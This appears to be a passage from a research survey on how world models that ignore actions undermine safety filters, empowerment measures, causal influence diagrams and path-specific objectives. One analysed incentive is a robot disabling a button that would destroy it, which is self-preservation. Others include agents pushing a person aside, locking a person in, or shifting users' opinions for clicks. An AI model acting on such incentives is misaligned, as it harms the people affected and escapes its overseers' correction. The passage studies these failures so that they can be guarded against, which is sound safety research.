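With a threshold of zero, the filter accepts both actions when the value is positive and rejects both when it is negative. The value changes sign at a breakage rate of about 9% per step for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99. The larger discount factor extends the filter's horizon to roughly 100 steps, and a vase with a 2% chance of breaking at each step will probably break within that time.

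Mostly safe data therefore tend to produce a filter that accepts everything. This failure is silent because a filter that never intervenes looks the same as one guarding a robot that never does anything dangerous. Data rich in failures tend to produce a filter that rejects everything. An operator would soon notice the constant overrides, but until then the robot is not safe, because the filter may reject waiting and replace it with the short cut.

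Engineers can set the threshold from recorded unsafe actions so that the filter misses only a chosen share of them. If the model ignores actions, a threshold that catches the unsafe actions in a state also rejects the safe ones there. Mootz and colleagues showed the equivalent problem for states. They simulated 600 pairs of scenes in which the same push on a ball was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, because a block had moved. The world model's latent state hardly recorded the block. The filter rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. Its overall miss rate was close to the intended 2%, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

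### What biased data did to two filters

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and can turn left, go straight or turn right. After training on random actions, the filter kept the car clear of a round obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which escape was possible. They then trained a world model on data without right turns. The filter built on this model classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape.

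This fits the derivation, because every recorded car in those states went on to crash. But a model that predicted left turns and straight driving perfectly would give the same result if the search had no right turn to consider. The experiment shows that missing actions can make a filter too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the model ignored its action input.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports the opposite error. The car data contained 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones. The expert steered away whenever it came near the unsafe region and acted randomly elsewhere. A filter trained on these data classified many unsafe states as safe.

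A model insensitive to actions would make this error, since cars near the obstacle almost always turned away in the recordings. Seo and colleagues attribute the error to unfamiliar situations instead. In one example, their model predicted that a car entering a region absent from the data would jump to a safe place. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that long predictions drift in a similar way towards latent states that the data covers well. The test by Seo and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because it didn't vary the action while holding the state fixed.

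### Does a penalty for model uncertainty help?

Seo and colleagues' solution, UNISafe, trains several predictors of the next latent state and measures their disagreement u about each state and action. It treats a disagreement above a calibrated limit u_max as a failure, by changing the margin to

min{ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u)}

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The disagreement can differ between actions even when the main model predicts the same future for all of them, so the filter can reject an unfamiliar action and accept a familiar one. It will also reject unfamiliar actions that are safe. If every predictor ignores the action, the disagreement is the same for all actions and the penalty restores nothing.

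They tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions. The test did not measure whether the predicted effects of those actions were accurate.

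*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the model's observed errors instead. After each step, the filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the camera. It then uses the lowest value in a range of states around the next prediction, and the range is wider if recent errors were large. In one simulation, a slippery patch made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. The car avoided the obstacle with this filter and crashed with the earlier ones. In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin while the model received delayed images. The filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

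With an insensitive model, this range would have the same centre and width for every action, and so the same lowest value. Large errors could switch the filter from accepting every action to rejecting every action, which might stop the robot in time but would not identify a safe action. The filter only observes the outcomes of actions the robot takes, so the errors may stay small while the robot behaves like the expert.

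### Hazards the camera does not show

A safety filter can respond to danger early and still choose the wrong action. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safe response was to lift the pan before the wax overheated, but an ordinary colour camera shows temperature poorly.

One world model learned from colour images alone. A second also took only colour images as input, but during training it had to reconstruct infrared images, which show heat. In 20 trials each, the safety policy lifted the pan 15% of the time with the first model and every time with the second. The colour-only filter usually intervened before the wax overheated, so late detection does not explain the difference.

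In one example from the colour-only model, the predicted images correctly showed the pan rising, but the classifier labelled the predicted states as failures. The model responded to the action but got its effect on safety wrong, so a test that only measured changes in the predicted image would have missed the fault. The model's safety predictions were fairly accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.90 on recorded action sequences, where 1 is perfect.

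A simulated vehicle on a hotplate had a similar problem. Its colour camera showed burns only after it had left the plate, so the safety policy learned to keep it on the plate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model, which poorly captured how actions affect the hidden temperature. They did not compare the model's predictions for several actions from the same state, which would show how much it ignored that effect.

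### Can current models tell which action is safe?

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Robot policies that follow written instructions proposed up to 16 short action sequences at a time. An exact copy of the simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the filter chose the one with the fewest safety violations, such as pushing the wrong object or gripping too hard. If every option was unsafe, the filter also tried lifting the arm. For one policy on a set of longer tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%.

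Bolla then trained six networks to predict which sequences would be unsafe. Five received the proposed actions and one received only the state. Each network's score is the chance that it rates a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Comparison | Five networks with actions | Network without actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from different states | 0.778 to 0.864 | 0.864 |
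| Actions in the same state | 0.551 to 0.560 | 0.5 by construction |

The networks could recognise dangerous situations, but giving them the proposed action as input barely helped them choose a safe one. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe options, so training did little to make the networks use the action. World models did no better, and one that predicted latent image features scored 0.46 and 0.45 on two sets of tasks.

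These scores don't prove that the models ignored actions. All 16 options came from the same policy, so many were probably alike, and a model might still distinguish more different actions. Small errors in the state can also degrade the ranking. Bolla kept the simulator's physics exact but shifted the objects by a median of 2.35 mm. The simulator still detected unsafe proposals with a score of 0.95, but its choice was safe in only 61% of cases, down from 100%.

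Choosing among the policy's own options mattered less than having a good fallback. When the filter skipped that choice and tried only the lifting motions, its safety rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on another. The simulator still had to predict whether lifting was safer than the proposed action, so this result doesn't show that an alarm based only on the state would be enough.

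### Filters that rely less on predicted effects

Some filters learn a safety score for each action without predicting the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) found that this kind of score worked better under changed conditions than a state-only score combined with an inaccurate dynamics model. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a walking robot whose filter learns from stored experience, with an optional world model. Bolla's networks also take the action as a direct input, so this approach still needs data in which similar states led to different outcomes.

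Another approach limits what a faulty model can do. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a fixed geometric check rejects unsafe motions, and a learned model only ranks the rest. In 600 simulated episodes, adding the model raised task success by 7 percentage points over the check alone. If the model ignored actions, its ranking would be arbitrary, but the check would still reject the same motions. The check covers the robot's shape, limits and known obstacles, so it would not stop a robot from spilling a bag of sweets.

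None of these studies varied how strongly a world model responds to actions and then counted the failures its filter prevented. Gaggar and colleagues' action-perturbation score could measure that response, but they did not test a safety filter.

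## What happens to empowerment?

*Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later. Some researchers use it to guide an agent's own behaviour, and others use it to build assistants that leave people with more control. A world model that ignores actions gives an empowerment of zero in every state. Under such a model, every action passes a rule against reducing a person's empowerment and fails a rule that requires a minimum above zero.

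### From actions to bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), took the idea from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a telephone line is the most information its output can carry about its input. They treated the world as such a line. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is what the agent senses n steps later. In terms of states, with A for the action sequence:

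E_n(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_n | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. For a single step, I is the conditional mutual information from the earlier loss calculation, which is the average of log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)], where p(s′ | s) is the prediction averaged over the actions. For the vase, I was 0.141 bits when the behaviour policy chose the actions, and the best distribution gives 1 bit. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the maximum *potential* empowerment and the amount that a particular policy achieves *effective* empowerment. Recordings of a careful expert can therefore show low effective empowerment even when the robot's potential empowerment in the same room is high.

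If the predictions do not depend on the action, p(s′ | s, a) is the same distribution for every a. Averaging over actions leaves it unchanged, so the ratio in the formula is always 1 and its logarithm is 0. This holds for every p(a), so empowerment, which is the maximum over p(a), is also zero. If the model ignores the action at every step, the predicted state after n steps doesn't depend on the action sequence, so n-step empowerment is zero too.

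In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many next states the agent can reach. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The second term is zero because the action determines the next state. The first is largest, at log₂ k, when the agent is equally likely to reach each of the k possible next states. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment.

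The robot can leave the vase intact or break it, so its correct one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once the vase is broken, its empowerment is zero. The table gives the capacity calculated from the model's predictions when the vase is intact.

| Response fraction b | Predicted breakage, waiting | Predicted breakage, short cut | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 1% | 51% | 0.293 bits |
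| 0.1 | 1.8% | 11.8% | 0.032 bits |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0 bits |

Empowerment shrinks faster than the reachability penalty, which fell in proportion to b. When a model carries a tenth of the true effect, only about 3% of the empowerment remains. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes any empowerment value an agent computes as an approximation that depends on the quality of its world model. *VIScore* (2026) tests raw empowerment as a diagnostic of the model itself.

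### An agent that seeks its own empowerment

Salge and colleagues explain that an agent without a task might seek empowerment because states with many options prepare it well for whatever comes next. Their example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) reward agents for reaching highly empowered states before giving them a task.

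With a correct model, such an agent has a reason to avoid breaking the vase, because breaking it removes an option. If the model ignores actions entirely, every state earns zero reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. A developer would probably notice that the agent wasn't improving.

A reward can also be flat when nothing is wrong with the model. In Schneider and colleagues' gridworld, an agent could reach almost any cell from almost any other within 32 steps, so empowerment hardly varied between cells. It was high everywhere, whereas a model that ignores actions makes it zero everywhere.

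A model that ignores actions only in some states is harder to recognise. The agent will prefer states where its model responds to actions, which need not be the states where it has most control. Nam and colleagues found weaker responses where the expert had little choice given the goal, so an agent with such a model would underestimate its control in those states. For safety, this is probably the least worrying use of a faulty estimate, because an agent that underestimates its own influence has less reason to seek more of it.

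### An assistant that raises a person's empowerment

An assistant can also try to increase someone else's empowerment without having to guess what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces several versions of this idea. In one, Du and colleagues (2020) add the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward and estimate that empowerment from the variety of final states the person could reach.

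If the world model ignores the person's actions, the added empowerment term is always zero and the assistant pursues only the ordinary reward. It may still look competent, so the failure could go unnoticed. An assistant with no other reward would have no reason to prefer any action, and its user would soon notice that it was useless.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing and code. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose likelihood stays above a threshold. The person can skip the boilerplate and concentrate on design decisions. The assistant acts only when the estimate of how much the person has left to decide is low. If the language model were too confident about what the person would write, the assistant would take over decisions that were still open.

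### Rules against a loss of control

Designers could also use a measure of human power as a constraint on some other task. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention two such constraints for their own measure: long-term human power must not decrease over time, or it must not fall below its starting value. They warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy and do not adopt them.

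Suppose a person in a room with an unlocked door can stay or leave, so their empowerment is 1 bit. A robot considers locking the door, which would reduce their empowerment to zero.

| Rule for the person's empowerment | Correct model | Model that ignores the person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| No fall from its present value | Forbids locking | Allows locking |
| No fall below its starting value | Forbids locking | Allows locking |
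| At least 0.5 bits | Forbids locking, allows leaving the door open | Forbids both |

The first two rules check whether one estimate is lower than another, which never happens when every estimate is zero. The third compares an estimate with a fixed number. No action can satisfy that rule, so the robot has to stop, and its operators learn that something is wrong.

A minimum on empowerment has a drawback even when the model is correct. If the person is already locked in and the robot needs several steps to fetch the key, the person's empowerment stays at zero during those steps, and each one breaks the rule. A minimum can also miss a partial fault in the model. With b at 0.5, the estimate for the open door could be 0.293 bits, which would satisfy a minimum of 0.25.

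Partial faults can also make a real loss of empowerment look small enough for a rule against such losses to allow it. Estimates fluctuate in practice, so a designer would probably tolerate small drops. If the person left the room in 2% of the recorded steps and the model's response fraction for their actions is 0.1, the numbers are the same as for the vase. Locking the door then appears to reduce the person's empowerment by 0.032 bits, which is within a tolerance of 0.05 bits, so the rule would allow it.

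### When the model follows the robot but ignores the person

A world model for a shared room has two action inputs, one for the robot and one for the person. The person's empowerment depends on how the model's predictions change with the person's input, given how the robot is expected to act.

A world model is likely to respond less to the person's actions than to the robot's. The robot's commands are usually in its log, but the person's actions often have to be inferred from video, and Li and colleagues found that a pretrained video model could learn to disregard inferred actions. Recent frames may also show what the person is about to do, so the model may have less need for the inferred action. A model that ignored the person's actions could still correctly predict that the robot's command will lock the door, and it would pass any test that varied only the robot's commands. But the person's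 empowerment, calculated with that model, would be zero both before and after the door was locked.

The experiments on loss of human control have used simulated worlds in which everyone's actions have effects. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small gridworlds with boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant to help the user, then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps. *Disempowerment* is how far this falls below the bystander's effective empowerment when the assistant acts at random.

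The tests covered 100 random layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. One that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box.

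If the model had ignored the bystander's actions, both quantities that Yang and colleagues subtract would have been zero, so they would have measured no disempowerment in any layout.

They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. The method requires the assistant to know which actions each bystander can take. If the assistant used a learned model, the model's predictions would also have to depend on those actions.

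Other people can also lower an agent's estimate of its own empowerment. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that an agent has less empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict, so agents that maximise empowerment avoid each other. The same incentive could lead a robot to make people more predictable, for example by restricting where they can go.

The opposite error is also possible. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), an outside schedule drives the changes in a small simulated world. A model that wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's choice gives an empowerment of 1 bit, while the correct model gives zero. A learned model could make the same mistake about a person who presses the button at a crossing just before the lights were due to change anyway. The person would then seem to meet a minimum of 0.5 bits despite having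 no control over the lights.

### A low estimate may be the estimator's fault

Blahut–Arimoto, a standard algorithm, computes the capacity exactly when there are few actions and the horizon is short. But the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out. Five actions over 32 steps give about 2 × 10²² sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) adds that the sampling needed for continuous states is too slow for a working robot.

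Many later methods use an *inverse model*, which predicts the action taken between two successive states. If its predictions are good, the outcome must contain information about the action. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* traces several of these estimators to a bound by Barber and Agakov. Belikov (2026) derives the bound step by step in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*.

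Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action before seeing the outcome, minus the uncertainty afterwards:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first part is known, because the policy π that chooses the actions is known. The second needs the true probability of each action given the outcome, for which the learned guess q(a | s, s′) stands in. This substitution gives

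I(A; S′ | s) = average of [log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)] + average of KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p and the guesses. Since it is never negative, dropping it leaves an estimate that can only be too low:

estimate ≤ I(A; S′ | s) ≤ empowerment

The first gap is the error of the inverse model, and the second appears when the policy does not make full use of the available actions. Both are easy to see in the vase room with a perfect simulator:

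- If the robot takes each action half the time and the inverse model always identifies it, the estimate is the correct 1 bit.
- If the inverse model gives the right action a probability of only 0.75, the estimate is 0.585 bits.
- If an untrained inverse model gives both actions a probability of 0.5, the estimate is zero.
- If the inverse model is perfect but the robot takes the short cut only 2% of the time, the estimate is 0.141 bits.

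A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent is powerless, that the inverse model is poor or that the policy is too repetitive. If the transitions come from a world model, it may also mean that the world model ignores actions. Even the best inverse model could not then use the outcome to infer the action. An inverse model trained on real transitions could do even worse, because it would often assign a very low probability to the action given to the world model. The estimate could then fall far below zero, which would indicate a fault because the true value cannot be negative.

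Belikov notes that estimating empowerment from forward predictions requires the whole distribution of possible next states, and that a simple predictor may instead give a single guess that falls between those states and matches no real outcome.

Because the estimate is a lower bound, a person's true empowerment meets any minimum that the estimate meets, provided the transitions are realistic and the sampling error is small. Any rule above that compares two estimates has no such guarantee, because the difference between two lower bounds doesn't limit the true change. For example, empowerment could fall from 1 bit to 0.3 while the estimate stayed at 0.3, if the inverse model was poor in the first state and accurate in the second.

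### Is empowerment what people want?

Even a perfect estimate of empowerment would not distinguish the outcomes people care about from those they don't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four goals and three time steps. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets a person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing they care about, and it scores 9 bits. Another policy disables the switches and makes every goal achievable, but it scores only 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first.

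Swapping the effects of a person's controls raises a similar problem. If every button now does what another button used to do, the channel capacity from buttons to outcomes is unchanged, but a person who expects the old layout will keep getting the wrong result.

Ji and colleagues partly defend empowerment. They prove that when there are finitely many states and all directions of reward are equally likely, a state's potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent there can adapt to a new task. The guarantee fails if some kinds of reward are more likely than others. In continuous worlds, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for adapting.

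Heitzig and Potham reply to the objection with a different measure, which counts the goals a person could achieve:

power = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

C_g is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is above 1, which favours reliable success, and the suggested value is 2. The measure doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goals. It also accounts for human error, so a robot using it would offer a manageable number of options, whereas one maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible.

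In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a simulated robot learned from an earlier version of this measure. A locked door separated a person from part of a gridworld. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go.

An insensitive model can do more damage to this measure than to empowerment. Suppose a person at a junction can go left or right, and went each way in half the recordings. With ζ at 2 and no discount, their true power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A model that ignores their choice gives each goal a probability of 1/2 whatever they try, so their estimated power is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. If the robot blocks the right-hand path, the person is certain to go left, and the estimate rises to log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits.

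The person has lost one bit of power, but the model predicts a gain of one bit. A robot that maximised this measure would have a reason to block the path. Empowerment would give it no such reason, because it would be zero whether or not the path was blocked. The 2026 version also counts the person's current state as an achieved goal, which changes the faulty values to about 0.58 bits before blocking and 1 bit after, so the model still predicts a gain. This error occurs because the measure rewards reliable outcomes and the faulty model treats the person's freedom as chance. This is a derivation, and neither paper tests it.

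Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, leading to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. Even with a correct model, their measure creates incentives that some people would object to. In their analysis, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help.

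Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that the measure's guarantees apply to real people only as far as the robot's model of them is accurate. They also propose a check that uses records of real interactions instead of predictions. It compares how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. With four equally likely goals, exactly one of which is achieved each time, the chance rate is 25%. If people succeed 90% of the time, the outcomes carry at least 1.37 bits of information about what they were trying to do. This lower bound falls to zero if their success rate drops to 25%.

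The measure rises again if people fail more often than chance, so an operator has to look at the success rate as well. The check also needs a record of what each person was trying to achieve, and can detect a loss of control only after people have experienced one.

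## What happens to causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them?

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the outcomes that earn the agent reward. Researchers use it to work out what the agent has an incentive to control. If the arrows come from a world model that ignores actions, the arrow leaving the decision disappears, and the diagram shows no incentive. Some related calculations depend on what would have happened in the same episode if the agent had acted differently, which even a perfect world model can't determine.

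### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. In its simplest form, the diagram has a decision (which post to show), a chance event (the user's opinion) and a utility (clicks). One arrow runs from the post to the opinion, because posts can change minds. Arrows also run from both the post and the opinion to clicks. An arrow into a decision would mean that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it decides. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same kind of diagram to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

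The designers want the system to find interesting posts, not to make users easier to predict. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can gain utility by using its decision to control that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. The user's opinion after seeing the post meets this test, because a path runs from the post through that opinion to clicks. The user's original opinion does not, because no arrow leads to it from the post, so the system can't change it even though it might gain from doing so.

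If the path exists, the real system may or may not have an incentive, but without the path, no choice of probabilities or rewards can create one. "No incentive" is therefore the firmer conclusion, and it is the conclusion that a missing arrow produces.

The test does not cover side effects. In the vase room, the robot's reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot has no incentive to break it, but taking the shortcut breaks it anyway.

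### How a learned model supplies the arrows

One way to find arrows is to measure conditional mutual information, the quantity used earlier to calculate what a model loses by ignoring the action. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a measure of this kind to detect an arrow and express its strength, with zero meaning there is no arrow.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it with a learned model. They train a network to predict an object's next state, sample K actions at random and compute

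C(s) = (1/K) Σ_k KL(prediction for action a_k ‖ average of all K predictions)

Seitzer and colleagues conclude that the agent can influence the object in state s if C(s) is above a threshold. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object, a randomly chosen moment with influence scored higher than a randomly chosen moment without it 97% of the time. A learned model can therefore find arrows, but Seitzer and colleagues warn that its training data must cover the sampled actions.

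If the model ignores actions, every prediction equals the average, so C(s) is zero and the arrow disappears. The arrow can also disappear if the model responds only weakly to actions. Suppose an inflammatory post always agitates a calm user, a neutral one never does, and 2% of the recorded posts were inflammatory. These numbers match the vase example, so if the two posts are sampled equally, a response fraction of 0.1 gives a C(s) of 0.032 bits, compared with 1 bit for a full response. A threshold of 0.05 bits would then remove the arrow.

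The only remaining arrows run from the post to clicks and from the opinion to clicks. No path runs from the post through the opinion to clicks, so the test finds no incentive to change opinions. The theorem still holds for this diagram, but the diagram is wrong.

A missing arrow can also make the model worse. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (2024) turns similar estimates into yes-or-no decisions about which inputs the model uses to predict each variable. If an estimate wrongly rules out the action, the model can't learn the action's effect on that variable, even with further training.

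A model that ignores actions only in some states is less of a problem for a diagram that covers every state. Seitzer and colleagues point out that such a diagram needs an arrow if the action can have an effect in at least one state, so a clear response in one state is enough to keep the arrow. A diagram for a single state could still lose the arrow if the model ignores actions there.

Hidden confounding can cause the opposite error. In Yu's hidden-coin example, the model would produce a strong arrow even in the world where the action does nothing. Kori and Russo (2026), who draw a learned world model as an influence diagram in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, also require good coverage and no hidden confounder before reading the model's predictions as effects of actions.

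### Drawing the arrows by hand

Engineers can draw many arrows without a world model. Everitt and colleagues note that an analyst must know the causal relationships, but that these often follow from how the system is designed. Engineers who wrote the reward know that it depends on clicks, and they can draw an arrow from posts to opinions because posts might change them. It is safer to include doubtful arrows, since an unnecessary arrow may cause a false alarm, but a missing one may hide an incentive.

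The designers can also remove an arrow by changing the system. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinion then no longer affect the reward, whatever the world model predicts. This works only if the separate model's predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts on the user.

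A hand-drawn diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and a world model that underestimates the effects of actions will underestimate the incentive too. Suppose agitated users click 30% of the time and calm users 10%, whichever post they see. The inflammatory post gets the most clicks because it agitates users. If the system showed that post but the user kept the opinion that a neutral post would have left, the click rate would fall from 30% to 10%. This 20-point difference measures the incentive to change the user's opinion. A model with response fraction b estimates the difference as only 20b points, or 2 points when b is 0.1. When b is zero, the estimated incentive is zero even though the diagram still shows a path. This mismatch should prompt the designers to check the model.

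In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws the diagram itself and consults it before acting. With this method, GPT-4o refused 47% of tests involving risky code, compared with 31% with the benchmark's own safety prompt. A program checks the diagram for faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but not whether its arrows are correct. If the language model leaves out the arrow from "run the script" to "files deleted", the diagram can still pass if other arrows connect both nodes.

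### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove an incentive instead of just detecting it. They start by identifying the *delicate* part of the world, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a user's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action:

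score(a) = U(a, Z_default)

Here U is the utility and Z_default is the value of the delicate part after the default action. The agent gets no credit for anything it gains by changing Z.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the person still counts as blocking the short way after being pushed, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person later falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

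Suppose a world model predicts where the person will be, and the agent that produced the training data pushed people in 2% of the time. The table shows the score for pushing the person and then trying the short way once. The long way always scores 1.

| How the score is calculated | Correct model | b = 0.1 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility, as the model predicts it | 10 | 1.18 | 0.2 |
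| Path-specific, with the person's position set to the predicted default | 0 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Reward actually received, minus the predicted gain from moving the person | 0 | 9 | 10 |

When the estimated effect of pushing is zero, the path-specific objective equals the ordinary one, as the last column shows for the top two rows. This is harmless if the agent plans entirely with the faulty model, because the agent doesn't expect to gain from pushing. At b = 0.1, the ordinary planner pushes the person, but the path-specific one still doesn't.

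The bottom row is a variant that Farquhar and colleagues do not propose, though it is equivalent to theirs when the model is correct. An agent that learns from real rewards will discover that pushing yields a reward of 10, but a model that ignores actions will estimate that pushing has no effect, so the agent will subtract nothing. It will then push the person whenever b is below 0.9. Replacing the delicate value is therefore safer than subtracting an estimated effect.

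Replacement can still go wrong if the default is wrong. Suppose people are pushed half the time in the training data. A model that ignores actions predicts a 50% chance that the path will clear even if the agent does nothing. Waiting and then trying the short way scores 5, so the agent prefers that to the long way, even though the person may never move. Pushing the person while waiting also scores 5, so the objective favors neither pushing nor refraining.

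The simplest default keeps the delicate part at its current value, so it needs no prediction. Farquhar and colleagues tested a fixed default of this kind and two defaults that change over time in a simulated recommender. All three reduced the change in users' preferences by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The default based on an alternative policy did slightly better than the other two.

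Some change in preferences remained, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had this effect. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are also safe, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*.

### Two worlds that no data can tell apart

Farquhar and colleagues also point out that experiments can't generally measure path-specific effects over more than one step. Suppose today's post changes a user's loyalty, which affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. The designers want to count the effect on clicks but not the one on opinions. For the same episode, they need the loyalty that follows the chosen post to calculate clicks and the loyalty that follows the default post to calculate opinions, but the user sees only one of the two posts.

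A small example shows why more data doesn't solve this. A robot can pass a vase on the left or on the right. A draught that it can't detect is present half the time. Consider two possible worlds:

| World | Action | With the draught | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Left | Breaks | Survives |
| Matched | Right | Breaks | Survives |
| Mirrored | Left | Breaks | Survives |
| Mirrored | Right | Survives | Breaks |

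In both worlds, each action breaks the vase half the time, so a model trained on any number of runs will correctly predict 50% for both. Suppose the robot passes on the left and the vase breaks. If it had passed on the right, the vase would still have broken in the matched world but survived in the mirrored one.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a version with continuous outcomes. One action produces a random number U between 0 and 1, and the other produces U in one world and 1 − U in another. After an outcome of 0.9, the other action would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, though all the data look the same in both.

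The paper also proves that a more powerful generative model doesn't help. Such a model turns random noise into an outcome, but training fixes only the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. It doesn't fix which outcome a given noise value produces, so inferring the noise behind a past outcome and reusing it with another action doesn't give a unique answer. For example, replacing the noise u with 1 − u for one action alone would change that answer without changing any of the model's predictions.

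*WhatIf* proves a similar result and explains what it means for decisions. The data determine the average gain from switching actions, which is zero for the vase, but not how often switching makes things worse. Going right instead of left never makes things worse in the matched world, but it does half the time in the mirrored one.

The uncertainty is smaller when one action is clearly more dangerous. If waiting breaks a vase 2% of the time and the short cut breaks it 90% of the time, then in 88% to 90% of all cases the short cut breaks a vase that waiting would have left intact. There is no uncertainty if the recorded state and the action fully determine the outcome, as in the original vase room.

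### Using what actually happened

Extra assumptions can make the question answerable. In the driving study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues assumed that other road users would not react to the changed action, so a car that pulled out in the recording would still have pulled out.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 186 simulated cases by rerunning the same scene with a different action. Their score is 0 if the prediction leaves out the event and 1 if it matches the rerun. Two driving models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall when given only the earlier frames and the new action. Adding evidence from the rest of the recording raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70.

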